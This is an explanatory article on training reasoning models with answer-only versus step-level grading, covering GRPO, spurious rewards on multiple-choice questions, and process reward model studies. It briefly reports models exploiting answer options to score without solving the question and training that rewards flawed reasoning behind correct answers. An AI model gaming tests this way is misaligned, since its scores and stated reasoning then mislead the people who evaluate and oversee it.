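# Training on chains of thought: checking the reasoning as well as the final answer

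## What a reasoning model writes and what can be graded

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a question, it can answer at once or first write out the working that leads to the answer. Researchers call this working a chain of thought. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) say the main reason for having models write one is to improve their performance. A person or another model can also read and check the chain of thought.

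Developers now train for this directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of language model training, Lambert (2026) names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to succeed with the method, and says the whole industry adopted it soon afterwards. The method needs a grade for every output. Grading the answer is usually easy, because a program can compare it with an answer key. Grading the reasoning is a separate and much harder task, because a model can reach the right answer through steps that make no sense.

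An output therefore has two parts, the chain of thought and the final answer. In an example from Lambert, a model has to add up the prime numbers below 20. Its chain of thought lists the eight primes and adds them one at a time until it reaches 77. It then gives 77 in a box as its final answer. The box is a typesetting convention that lets a simple text search extract the answer, whatever comes before it.

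The chain of thought can be divided further into steps. A step is any unit that a reader can judge on its own, often one line or one inference. Running prose has no obvious boundaries between steps, so researchers impose them. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, treated each output as a list of lines, with the final answer on the last line. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, first trained their model to put each step on its own line, purely to make the steps easy to separate. Yeadon and colleagues asked for numbered steps and a boxed answer. A current reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of working on a hard problem before it replies, so there can be many steps to judge.

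### Four outputs for one fraction

A model's output can have a correct final answer without valid reasoning, and the reverse is also possible. The final answer is correct if it matches the reference answer. The reasoning is valid if every step is true or follows from what came before, and the steps support the final answer.

Suppose the question is to simplify 16/64, and the options are (A) 1/8, (B) 1/4, (C) 1/6 and (D) 1/3. Here are four outputs a model might produce.

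| Steps | Letter written | Reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide top and bottom by 16: 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4. So 16/64 = 1/4. | B | valid | correct |
| Cancel the 6 in 16 against the 6 in 64. So 16/64 = 1/4. | B | invalid | correct |
| Divide top and bottom by 16: 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4. So 16/64 = 1/4. | A | valid | wrong |
| 16 goes into 64 eight times. So 16/64 = 1/8. | A | invalid | wrong |

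Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 happens to give the right value, but it isn't a valid operation, because the 6 in 16 stands for six and the 6 in 64 stands for sixty. On 26/64, the same method gives 2/4, while the true value is 13/32. Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists the only four proper fractions with a two-digit top and bottom on which the trick works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A model that has learned to cancel digits has learned a method that fails on almost all fractions, but a test consisting of only those four would never reveal this.

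People miss this too. *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (Ekhad, 2017), which the mathematician Doron Zeilberger published under his computer's name, retells a story from the author Haim Shapira, who simplified 64/16 in front of his students by striking out the sixes. A full minute passed before one of them objected.

The second row of the table is a false positive, meaning a correct final answer with invalid reasoning. Real models produce them even without trick questions. Uesato and colleagues give an example in which a model is asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly works out six masks a day. Then it writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", multiplies six by two, and gives the correct answer, 12. The researchers picked this output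 because it was so bad. In other false positives, the argument is missing. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) divides one small model's false positives into six types. In one type, called "Miracle Steps", the model completes a crucial step or reaches the answer in a way that the annotators could not connect to anything before it.

Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions from three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They labelled each solution's final answer and its first false step, if it had one. A step counted as false only if the model committed to a false claim, so abandoned approaches and omitted proofs did not count. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a correct answer and no error, 24 had a correct answer and at least one error, and 83 had a wrong answer. About 16% of the correct answers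 therefore came with flawed reasoning.

All 83 wrong answers had errors in their steps, so none fit the third combination, valid reasoning with a wrong answer. This is not very surprising, because the physics questions had no option letters to miscopy, and a wrong result normally means there was an error in the derivation. Whether an output fits the third combination also depends on where the grader draws the line between steps and answer. If the letter counts as the last step, as it would under the scheme of Uesato and colleagues, then writing "A" after deriving 1/4 is a false step, and the third output moves into the fourth row. Graders who judge the letter separately need the third row for such outputs.

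### How a score changes the model

Descriptions of this training use terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and adjusts towards whatever scores well. The policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. A rollout is one output sampled from the policy. The reward is the number a checker gives the rollout. The checker can be a person, a program or another model.

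In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program computes the reward, usually by comparing the final answer with a reference. In the prime-number example, the program extracts the boxed number and returns 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise. Lambert describes the training as a short cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating, often with the same questions.

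The adjustment works on probabilities. For a given output $y$ to a question $x$, calculus supplies the direction in which to nudge the model's parameters $\theta$ so that $y$ becomes more likely. The training program multiplies that direction by a score $A$:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives the output. A positive score makes the output more likely, and a negative score makes it less likely.

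The raw reward makes a poor score, because 1 out of 1 means little on a question that the model always gets right. What matters is how a rollout did compared with what the model usually manages. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheap way to measure this, group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The program samples a group of $G$ outputs to the same question, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives output $i$ the advantage

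$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the output then gets that same advantage. Two further terms in the objective restrain the update: one removes the incentive to push a token's probability far in a single round, and the other penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.

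Let the four outputs in the table be the group, and let the reward be 1 for the letter B and 0 for anything else. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training therefore reinforces crossing out the sixes as much per token as dividing by 16. It also discourages the sound division in the third output as much as the false claim in the fourth.

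Larger groups can make this more lopsided. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question. If 63 of them are wrong and the only correct one used the cancelling trick, that output has an advantage of about 7.9, against about −0.13 for each of the others. Training then strongly reinforces the rare success, which is useful when the reasoning is sound. Lambert notes that one later variant leaves out the division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions where nearly all the outputs are right or nearly all are wrong. That variant reinforces the rare success less strongly, but still does so regardless of whether the reasoning is sound.

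Whether flawed reasoning behind a correct answer matters depends on what the output is for. A pupil learning fractions needs steps that also work on the next problem, and Uesato and colleagues observe that in teaching, an answer without an understandable explanation can confuse more than it explains. Open problems have no answer key, so a checker can only assess the argument. People who want to oversee a model by reading its reasoning would like training to favour reasoning they can endorse, but OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) notes that rewarding the outcome alone "may reward an unaligned process".

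### Grading the end or grading the steps

Outcome supervision is training feedback that depends only on the final answer. Process supervision is feedback on the individual steps. Either kind can serve directly as a reward for the policy, or it can be used to train a separate reward model, which learns to imitate the feedback and can then score new, unlabeled outputs. Lightman and colleagues, for example, used both kinds only to train reward models, not to train the model that wrote the solutions.

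Given a problem and a solution, an outcome reward model estimates the probability that the solution's final answer is correct. It usually makes this prediction at every token, and Lightman and colleagues used the prediction at the last token as the score for the whole solution. To train the model, a program labels each solution correct or incorrect using the answer key, then copies that label onto every token. The second output in the table has the right final answer, so even its words about cancelling the sixes are labelled "correct". Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grading mislabels such false positives, which reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

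A process reward model takes in a problem and the solution up to some step, and puts out a judgment of the reasoning so far. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the standard form as

$$r_t = \sigma\big(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t})\big) \in (0, 1)$$

where $x$ is the problem, $s_{1:t}$ is the solution from its first step to step $t$, $f_\theta$ is the model, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training pushes $r_t$ towards 1 where the label says the step is correct and towards 0 where it says otherwise. A solution with several steps gets several scores, and whoever wants a single number has to combine them. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct: two steps at 0.9 and 0.8 make a solution at 0.72.

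Graders need a convention for labelling the steps that follow a mistake. In the second output, the line "So 16/64 = 1/4" is true, but it rests on an invalid cancellation. Uesato and colleagues labelled each step by whether the steps so far were correct, so everything from the first major mistake onwards counted as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues stopped supervising at the first incorrect step. They also allowed a neutral label, alongside positive and negative, for steps that are subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor idea.

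The group-relative calculation can also use step scores. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, a process reward model scores every step of every output in the group. The program normalises all those scores together, again by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones.

We can apply this to the four outputs, assuming that each has two steps and that a perfect process reward model scores them under the "so far" convention. The steps of the first and third outputs score 1 and those of the second and fourth score 0, which normalise to +1 and −1. Tokens in the opening step of the first output have an advantage of +2, and the words about cancelling the sixes have −2. The third output's steps get the same +2 and +1 as the first's, although it ends in the wrong letter. The letter comes after the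 last scored step, so its advantage is zero, and this reward does not teach the model to write B.

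## Why grading a single answer letter is the trivial case

Suppose a model has to answer the question about 16/64 with only a letter. One of the four possible outputs is right, and a program can grade the model's answer by comparing one character with the answer key. This checks the whole output, because the output is just that letter.

Even a short open answer is harder to grade than a single letter, because the same answer can be written in different ways. A model might write 2¹⁹ where the key has 524288, and the checker has to recognise that these are the same number. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (ByteDance Seed, 2025), the technical report on a reasoning model, gives this pair as an example on which the team's first checker, a language model, might give different verdicts on different runs. On a set of 456 cases that this checker handled unreliably, it judged 82.7% correctly, while a second checker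 that reasons before giving a verdict judged 99.3% correctly.

Luck is also fairly harmless when the output is a bare letter. If the model picks B at random and gets a reward, training makes B more likely on that question, and B is the right output whether the model guessed it or worked it out. At worst, the model becomes biased toward the letter B in general, which shuffling the options helps to prevent.

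When the model writes a chain of thought before its answer, the program still compares one character with the key, but the reward also applies to the reasoning, which may be several hundred tokens long. Even if the letter matches, the steps may be false, may not follow from each other or may not support the answer.

A wrong letter is equally weak evidence about the reasoning. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in exam questions with "none of the above". Models sometimes correctly ruled out the remaining options and then chose one of them anyway. In one case the reasoning arrived at "forest" but the model chose the letter for "home". The reasoning and the letter disagreed in 18% of outputs on the ordinary questions and in 50% after the change.

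### When the letter is enough

If someone only needs the answer, as with a program that sorts incoming mail into four folders, the share of correct letters measures what they want. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and varied when the model saw the options. Letter scores were also a good proxy for open-ended performance, as long as the model did all its reasoning before seeing the options.

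When the options came first, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher than they did on the same questions without options. A model can legitimately use the options by working out a roughly correct answer and picking the nearest one, but this accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. Some models also beat random guessing when they saw only the options and not the question. Qwen3 32B, an open reasoning model, did so by 13 points.

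The condition is hard to meet with reasoning models, because most of them start reasoning again once the options appear. In training on multiple-choice questions, the model normally sees the options from the start.

### How many rewarded chains are flawed

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write down the probability that a multiple-choice output earns a reward. There are two ways for this to happen:

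$$P(\text{reward}) = P(\text{right} \mid \text{valid})\,P(\text{valid}) + P(\text{right} \mid \text{invalid})\,P(\text{invalid})$$

Here "right" means the correct letter, and "valid" and "invalid" describe the reasoning. The second term is the probability of what they call a spurious reward, which is a reward for a false positive. They then split its first factor in two:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{invalid}) = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

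The number of options is $n$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of pure guessing, which picks the right letter one time in $n$. The rest of the weight goes to $s$, the model's systematic preference for the right option despite flawed reasoning. $s$ is high when the wrong options are weak, because the model can eliminate them without solving the problem.

To get a feel for the sizes, assume that valid reasoning always leads to the right letter and that invalid reasoning always ends in a guess, so $\lambda = 1$. If a share $v$ of the chains is valid, the flawed share of the rewarded chains is

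$$\frac{(1-v)/n}{v + (1-v)/n}$$

If 40 of 100 chains on four-option questions are valid, all 40 earn a reward. About 15 of the 60 invalid chains also earn one by guessing the correct letter, so about 27% of the 55 rewards go to flawed reasoning. If only 5 chains are valid, about 24 of the 95 invalid ones guess correctly, and most of the rewards go to flawed reasoning.

| Question format | Chance that a guess is right | Valid chains | Flawed share of rewarded chains |
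|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 25% | 40% | about 27% |
| Four options | 25% | 5% | about 83% |
| Ten options | 10% | 5% | about 66% |
| Open answer | 1% | 5% | about 16% |

Grading only the answer letter gives a decent training signal on questions the model mostly understands, but a poor one on hard questions. Adding more options helps, but on hard questions, even with ten options, most chains that reach the correct letter are flawed. Requiring an open answer helps much more, as long as the answer is hard to guess.

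Weak wrong options make the problem worse than the table suggests. Suppose that a model with an invalid chain guesses at random half the time and otherwise picks the right option 70% of the time. On a four-option question, an invalid chain then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.475. If 40% of chains are valid, the share of rewards that goes to invalid chains rises from 27% to about 42%. Strong wrong options reduce this share. If one of them is the result of a common mistake, a model that makes the mistake will choose it and get no reward.

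However, a model can eliminate wrong options without taking a false step. If the options for 16/64 were 3, 1/4, 7 and 12, a model could observe that the fraction is less than one and write B without simplifying the fraction. Its steps would all be true and would support the letter, so a checker that read them would be right to pass them, and the fault would be in the question.

Guo and colleagues also measured spurious rewards by having a language model judge sampled outputs and people verify its judgments. With two options, 24.1% of outputs reached the right letter through flawed reasoning, compared with 9.5% with ten options. If models with flawed reasoning had guessed at random, and flawed reasoning had been equally common in both cases, the rate would have fallen fivefold, but it fell by a factor of about 2.5. Eliminating wrong options before guessing could explain some of the difference,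 and models may also have reasoned badly more often with ten options.

### The lone success

Group-relative training makes the problem worse because it gives the largest advantages to rare successes, as in the earlier example with 64 outputs. Even in a group of eight, a lone success gets an advantage of about 2.65, while each of six successes gets about 0.58.

A success is also most likely to be a fluke when it is the only one in its group. A low success rate suggests that the model rarely reasons validly on the question, and the table above shows how that affects the rewards. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question will have exactly one success in about 27% of groups of eight.

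*Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA* (Schumann and Riezler, 2025) checks for this pattern on AQuA, a set of five-option maths word problems. It samples 32 outputs per question from two small Llama 3 models. When few outputs had the right letter, often none of the 32 had correct reasoning.

Their remedy is to estimate whether the model can solve the question at all. They define a question as solvable if the model's true success rate $\mu$ is higher than the rate for random guessing, $1/n$. The true rate is unknown, but the sample gives evidence about it. Starting from the assumption that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and observing $k$ successes in $G$ outputs, they get

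$$p_{\text{solvable}} = P\!\left(\mu > \tfrac{1}{n}\right) = \int_{1/n}^{1} \mathrm{Beta}(\mu;\, 1+k,\; 1+G-k)\, d\mu$$

The Beta distribution describes how plausible each value of $\mu$ is after the sample. With four options and eight outputs, the solvability is about 0.30 after one success and about 0.999 after six. Larger samples separate the cases better. Four successes in 32 is the same success rate as one in eight, but the solvability drops to about 0.06.

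The correction multiplies the advantage by this probability. Schumann and Riezler apply it to DrGRPO, the variant of group-relative training that leaves out the division by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = p_{\text{solvable}} \cdot \big(r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)\big)$$

Without the correction, the lone success in eight gets 0.875 and each of six successes gets 0.25. The correction removes nearly all of this difference by lowering the lone success to about 0.26 while leaving each of the six at about 0.25.

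A separate experiment supports weighting the questions like this. Schumann and Riezler grouped training questions by how many of 32 outputs were correct, picked one correct output for each question, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 2,000 of these examples from one group at a time. The model improved most when trained on questions it sometimes solved, and less when trained on those it solved nearly always or very rarely.

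They then trained Llama 3 1B on AQuA with the ordinary letter reward and the corrected one. The table gives the results on AQuA and on multiple-choice versions of two other maths benchmarks, MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K (school word problems). Process accuracy is the percentage of outputs with a correct letter whose reasoning is correct, according to a language model judge. The remaining outputs with a correct letter are false positives.

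| Model | AQuA: process | AQuA: letter | MATH: process | MATH: letter | GSM8K: process | GSM8K: letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.0 | 41.9 | 45.7 | 45.1 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| Letter reward (DrGRPO) | 63.7 | 58.9 | 46.3 | 62.5 | 71.2 | 77.4 |
| Letter reward with solvability | 65.0 | 59.5 | 50.0 | 62.6 | 73.5 | 78.2 |

The ordinary letter reward greatly improved the reasoning on AQuA, which fits the theory that answer rewards still favour valid reasoning because valid chains reach the correct answer more often. On MATH, the model's letter accuracy rose by 17 points, but a correct letter was hardly more likely than before to come with correct reasoning.

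The correction added between 1.3 and 3.7 points of process accuracy. The gain is larger than the variation between training runs on MATH and GSM8K but not on AQuA, and a significance test across the three benchmarks supports the improvement. Even with the correction, half of the correct answers on MATH had flawed reasoning, because the correction still uses only the answer letters. It can reduce the weight of a whole question, but it gives the same advantage to a correct answer reached by sound reasoning and one reached by nonsense. The correction also made the model's outputs less varied, and the model found at least one correct answer in four tries less often than with the ordinary reward.

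These figures depend on the judge, GPT-4.1, so Schumann and Riezler compared its judgments with those of human annotators on 200 solutions. The judge and the annotators agreed on 97%, and the judge was stricter in all six disagreements. In one, a solution gave $100 as the average of $25 and $75, then halved it in the next step and reached the right total. The judge rejected this solution, but the annotators accepted it. The judge also rejected 41 of 200 reference explanations from AQuA itself. Schumann and Riezler read those 41 and found an error in every one.

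Schumann and Riezler also used solvability to train an outcome reward model, labelling each correct output with its question's solvability instead of 1. They used the model to choose one output from those that gave the majority answer. For Llama 3 1B on AQuA, the chosen output's reasoning was correct 70.0% of the time, against 67.3% with ordinary labels and 47.0% with a random choice. Ordinary labels did better when the task was to find a correct answer, 66.3% to 63.1%.

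### Changing the wrong options

Guo and colleagues left the reward alone and worked on the questions. They took ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, and made versions with fewer options by removing wrong ones at random. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B on about 8,000 questions in each version and tested every resulting model on every version of 1,413 others. Some of the accuracies, in per cent:

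| Options in training | Llama, two-option test | Llama, ten-option test | Qwen, two-option test | Qwen, ten-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3 | 52.4 | 77.6 | 46.7 |
| 4 | 80.0 | 56.2 | 72.2 | 48.6 |
| 10 | 77.0 | 58.6 | 68.7 | 50.1 |

Models generally did best on tests with about as many options as they had seen in training. If lucky guesses were the only factor, training with ten options would have been best on every test. The match mattered partly because, after training on two options, both models chose A and B too often when there were ten letters to choose from. The same pattern appeared in a 14-billion-parameter model, the largest one trained.

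The strength of the wrong options also mattered, more than their number for Qwen and less for Llama. Every training question in this experiment had two options, and the researchers varied which wrong option they kept. They measured strength by sampling eight answers from a model and counting how often it chose each wrong option. On the ten-option test, Llama scored 49.4% after training with the weakest wrong option, 52.4% with a random one and 53.2% with the strongest. Qwen scored 39.9%, 46.7% and 47.0%. Most of the benefit came from avoiding very weak options, and using the strongest instead of a random one added less than a point. With weak options, the models soon got many questions right on every attempt and wrote shorter outputs, as one would expect if they were skipping the reasoning.

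Guo and colleagues turned this into a procedure called Iterative Distractor Curation (a "distractor" is a wrong option on a test), which runs for seven rounds. A model writes new wrong options, the model in training tries the question, and an option stays if it attracts mistakes. Once there are enough options, stronger new ones replace the weakest. Another check looks for options that mean the same as the correct answer. In a sample of 5,000 medical questions, the procedure had proposed such an option for 222, for instance "thiamine" where the answer was vitamin B1.

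The rate of spurious rewards was 26% in outputs from training with weak options and 11% in outputs from training with curated ones. Average accuracy on five medical benchmarks rose by about 3.2 points over the untrained models. Compared with ordinary training on the original questions, which is a fairer baseline, the gain was 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama.

Raman and colleagues are more sceptical about hard options. They found that models could still beat chance on MMLU-Pro without seeing the question, even though its options are harder and more numerous than those of its predecessor, MMLU. Reasoning models did so more easily than others. This result concerns testing, so it does not contradict the training gains, but it suggests that curated options will still leak some information. The 2026 version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model picks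 often misrepresents its actual mistake. This weakens one argument for keeping the options, namely that they expose a model's misconceptions. A wrong option can still prevent a spurious reward, though, because it only has to draw the flawed chain away from the right letter.

### Dropping or rewriting the questions

Several developers have chosen to remove the answer options. Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, excluded multiple-choice and true/false questions from reinforcement learning because they produce too many false positives. They also excluded proof questions, which have no short answer to match, and any remaining question that a model could answer within eight tries without reasoning. That last filter would remove most multiple-choice questions anyway, since eight independent guesses among four options include the right one about 90% of the time.

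ByteDance Seed kept its multiple-choice questions but rewrote them in fill-in-the-blank or short-answer form. *FEVO* (2025), which describes a finance model, does the same and turns the different options of one question into several open questions. Its training relies on the assumption that "a correct final response validates the entire reasoning trajectory". Rewriting the questions makes that assumption safer, but checking the answer still can't guarantee that the reasoning is correct.

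Deleting the options often leaves a question that can't be answered, such as "Which of the following statements is true?" Liu and colleagues found that only 48.9% of a sample of questions from MMLU-Pro, and 44.1% of those in the image-based benchmark MMMU, still made sense without their options. So they used a language model to rewrite each question according to its type. Some rewritten questions ask for a number in a stated unit, and others ask for a name and come with a list of accepted synonyms. If a question depends on its options, the model answering it must mark each one true or false. Five options allow 32 possible lists of marks, but if exactly one option is true, a model that assumes so still has a one-in-five chance of guessing the right list. Simple rules can grade between 70% and 96% of the rewritten questions, depending on the benchmark, and a language model judges the rest.

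Liu and colleagues also tested how training on answer letters affects open answers. They trained two small vision-language models, which take both images and text, on 5,000 multiple-choice questions. The larger model's accuracy on MMMU rose from 51.6% to 56.4% with options and fell from 21.4% to 17.1% without them. On MMLU-Pro, its accuracy barely changed in either format. Averaged over four benchmarks, its open-answer accuracy was 28.5% before training, 24.7% after training on multiple choice and 34.0% after training on rewritten questions. Its multiple-choice scores were similar after the two kinds of training, at 47.8% and 46.8% respectively. Some of the advantage of training on rewritten questions may come from extra data, since that set had about 20,000 questions.

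Guo and colleagues object that rewriting a question can change its meaning and throws away wrong options that experts designed with care. In their medical experiments, none of three ways of converting the questions beat training on the originals for Qwen, and all three did worse than curated options for both Qwen and Llama. But four of their five benchmarks were multiple choice. On the fifth, PubMedQA, which asks for short answers, training on curated options gave the best result for Qwen but did slightly worse than no training for Llama. The two groups disagree less than it seems, because they mostly measured different things. Liu and colleagues' results, which favour rewriting, are more relevant for a model that will face open questions, which is most of what users ask.

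Some researchers instead turn tasks with no single right answer into multiple-choice questions. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) pairs a better response with a worse one in random order and rewards the model for choosing the better one. This makes a letter check possible for almost any task, and preliminary experiments showed a substantial improvement on open-ended tasks. But with only two options, a random guess is right 50% of the time. If 40% of chains are valid, the same arithmetic as before shows that about 43% of the rewards go to flawed chains.

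## Experiments comparing answer grading with step grading

On open-ended questions, a flawed chain of thought seldom reaches the right answer by luck, so checking the steps may not add much. DeepMind tested this on school maths in 2022 and OpenAI on competition maths in 2023, both before the current reasoning models. They disagreed on whether checking steps improves final answers, probably because OpenAI had about 80 times as many step labels. Developers have since adopted training on answers, and researchers now debate whether rewarding answers alone improves the reasoning.

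### School maths, 2022

Uesato and colleagues built several versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model that differed in how much they learned from written reasoning. They used GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

Each version started from either a prompted model or a fine-tuned one. The prompted model was given five worked examples and no other human reasoning. The fine-tuned model learned to imitate the solutions that people had written for about 7,100 training problems. Uesato and colleagues count this imitation as process supervision because the model learns from every step.

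Some versions then went through expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The model writes 96 solutions to each problem, a filter keeps good ones, and the model trains on those before the next round. The researchers compared three filters:

- The answer filter keeps solutions that reach the right final answer.
- The outcome reward model keeps the solution it scores highest.
- The process reward model works one step at a time. The model proposes 96 versions of the next step, the reward model picks one, and the model continues from there.

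At test time, the model again wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose between them.

The process reward model needed human labels. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a "major mistake", meaning a step that contained something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Of 91 candidates, 21 passed the qualifying test. They produced 9,856 step labels across 1,560 solutions, all to problems where the fine-tuned model's majority-vote answer was wrong.

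The study measures final-answer error, the share of test problems where the chosen answer is wrong, and trace error, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. The researchers kept them separate because a program can easily discard wrong answers, while bad steps behind a right answer go unnoticed. To estimate trace error, annotators rated 200 correct-answer solutions from each model, with two ratings per solution.

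| Training | How one of 96 solutions was chosen | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%), with range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, answer filter | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| Human solutions, answer filter | Majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) |
| Prompt, answer filter | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
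| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |
| Human solutions, answer filter | Outcome reward model | 14.2 | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) |
| Prompt, outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |
| Human solutions, outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) |
| Human solutions, process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) |

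The top two rows compare a model trained on final answers with one trained on written steps. Their final-answer errors are almost the same, 23.5% and 22.3%, although the answer-trained model needed only one to four tokens of human labelling per question and the step-trained model needed hundreds. But the answer-trained model had a trace error of 19.8%, compared with 11.4% for the step-trained model. When an outcome reward model chose the solution, the gap in trace error was about the same, 12.4% against 4.4%.

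The bracketed ranges are wide. The low end counts a solution as flawed only if both raters found an error, and the high end counts it if either did. The raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but they would often have agreed by chance because most solutions were fine. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. Some disagreements were trivial. In one of five flawed solutions that Uesato and colleagues print, the marked error was a blank line. Still, the answer-trained model looks worse at both ends of the range in both comparisons, so its higher trace error doesn't depend on how strict the raters were. Differences of a point or less, as among the models with trace errors under 5%, are too small to be meaningful.

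It is hard to see any benefit from the human step labels, because the process reward model did about as well as the outcome reward model, which had learned only from final answers. Even the prompted model, which had seen only five human solutions, reached a trace error of 5.5% when trained against an outcome reward model.

This seems to be because the outcome reward model had learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. If a solution goes wrong at its fifth step, the answer label marks the first four steps "incorrect" too. But a reward model given only those four steps has no error to detect, so it predicts "correct", which matches the human label.

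That can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also holds on the last step alone. On that step, the two kinds of label differ only for solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so the outcome reward model must have given some of those solutions low scores. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers.

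Low trace error also seemed to help when the system could decline to answer. When the fine-tuned model skipped the 30% of problems where the reward model was least confident, its final-answer error fell about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%. The prompted, answer-trained model's error fell about threefold.

### Competition maths, 2023

Lightman and colleagues collected far more step labels and used harder problems, from the MATH benchmark. Their published dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The solutions came from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained with reinforcement learning.

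Stopping the labels at the first incorrect step kept labeling costs down and made the comparison with outcome supervision cleaner. Both kinds of supervision give the reward model the same information about a fully correct solution. When a solution contains a mistake, an outcome label shows only that there is one, while the step labels also show where the first mistake is.

The researchers selected "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, whereas it would learn little from a solution with an obvious error. Labelling ran over ten rounds, and the researchers retrained the model between rounds so that each round targeted its latest mistakes. As a result, only about 14% of the labelled solutions ended in a correct answer. The dataset is very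 useful for training a model to spot errors in general, but it contains few false positives, in which faulty reasoning reaches a correct answer.

To compare reward models, Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and used each model to select one solution per problem. The process reward model ranked solutions by the product of their step probabilities. Ranking by the lowest step probability instead changed the result by less than a point.

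The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer on 78.2% of problems, the outcome reward model on 72.4%, and a majority vote on 69.6%. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome reward model got slightly worse with more solutions, because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that it can rate above the correct ones.

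The two reward models had different training data, though. The outcome reward model learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, which made its dataset about ten times larger, but nobody had selected those solutions for being instructive. So the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model took the place of the human annotators. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

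- step labels from the large model, up to the first error;
- one label per solution from the large model, "correct" only if every step passed;
- one label per solution from the answer key.

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, from one solution per problem to 200. Whole-solution labels from the large model came next, and labels from the answer key came last. The solutions were the same, so the differences must come from the labels. Lightman and colleagues attribute the gap between the two kinds of whole-solution label to false positives, solutions that the answer key marks as correct despite faulty reasoning. The remaining advantage of step labels comes from showing where the error is.

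The small experiment may also explain why DeepMind saw so little benefit from step labels. In the experiment, a small number of step labels gave similar results to a large number of answer labels, and DeepMind's 2022 study compared roughly those amounts. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used different models and problems.

A transfer test used 234 questions from recent exams that the models could not have seen in training. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

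| Exam | Questions | Process reward model (%) | Outcome reward model (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 (maths competitions) | 84 | 53.2 | 49.1 | 32.8 |
| All | 234 | 72.9 | 63.8 | 61.3 |

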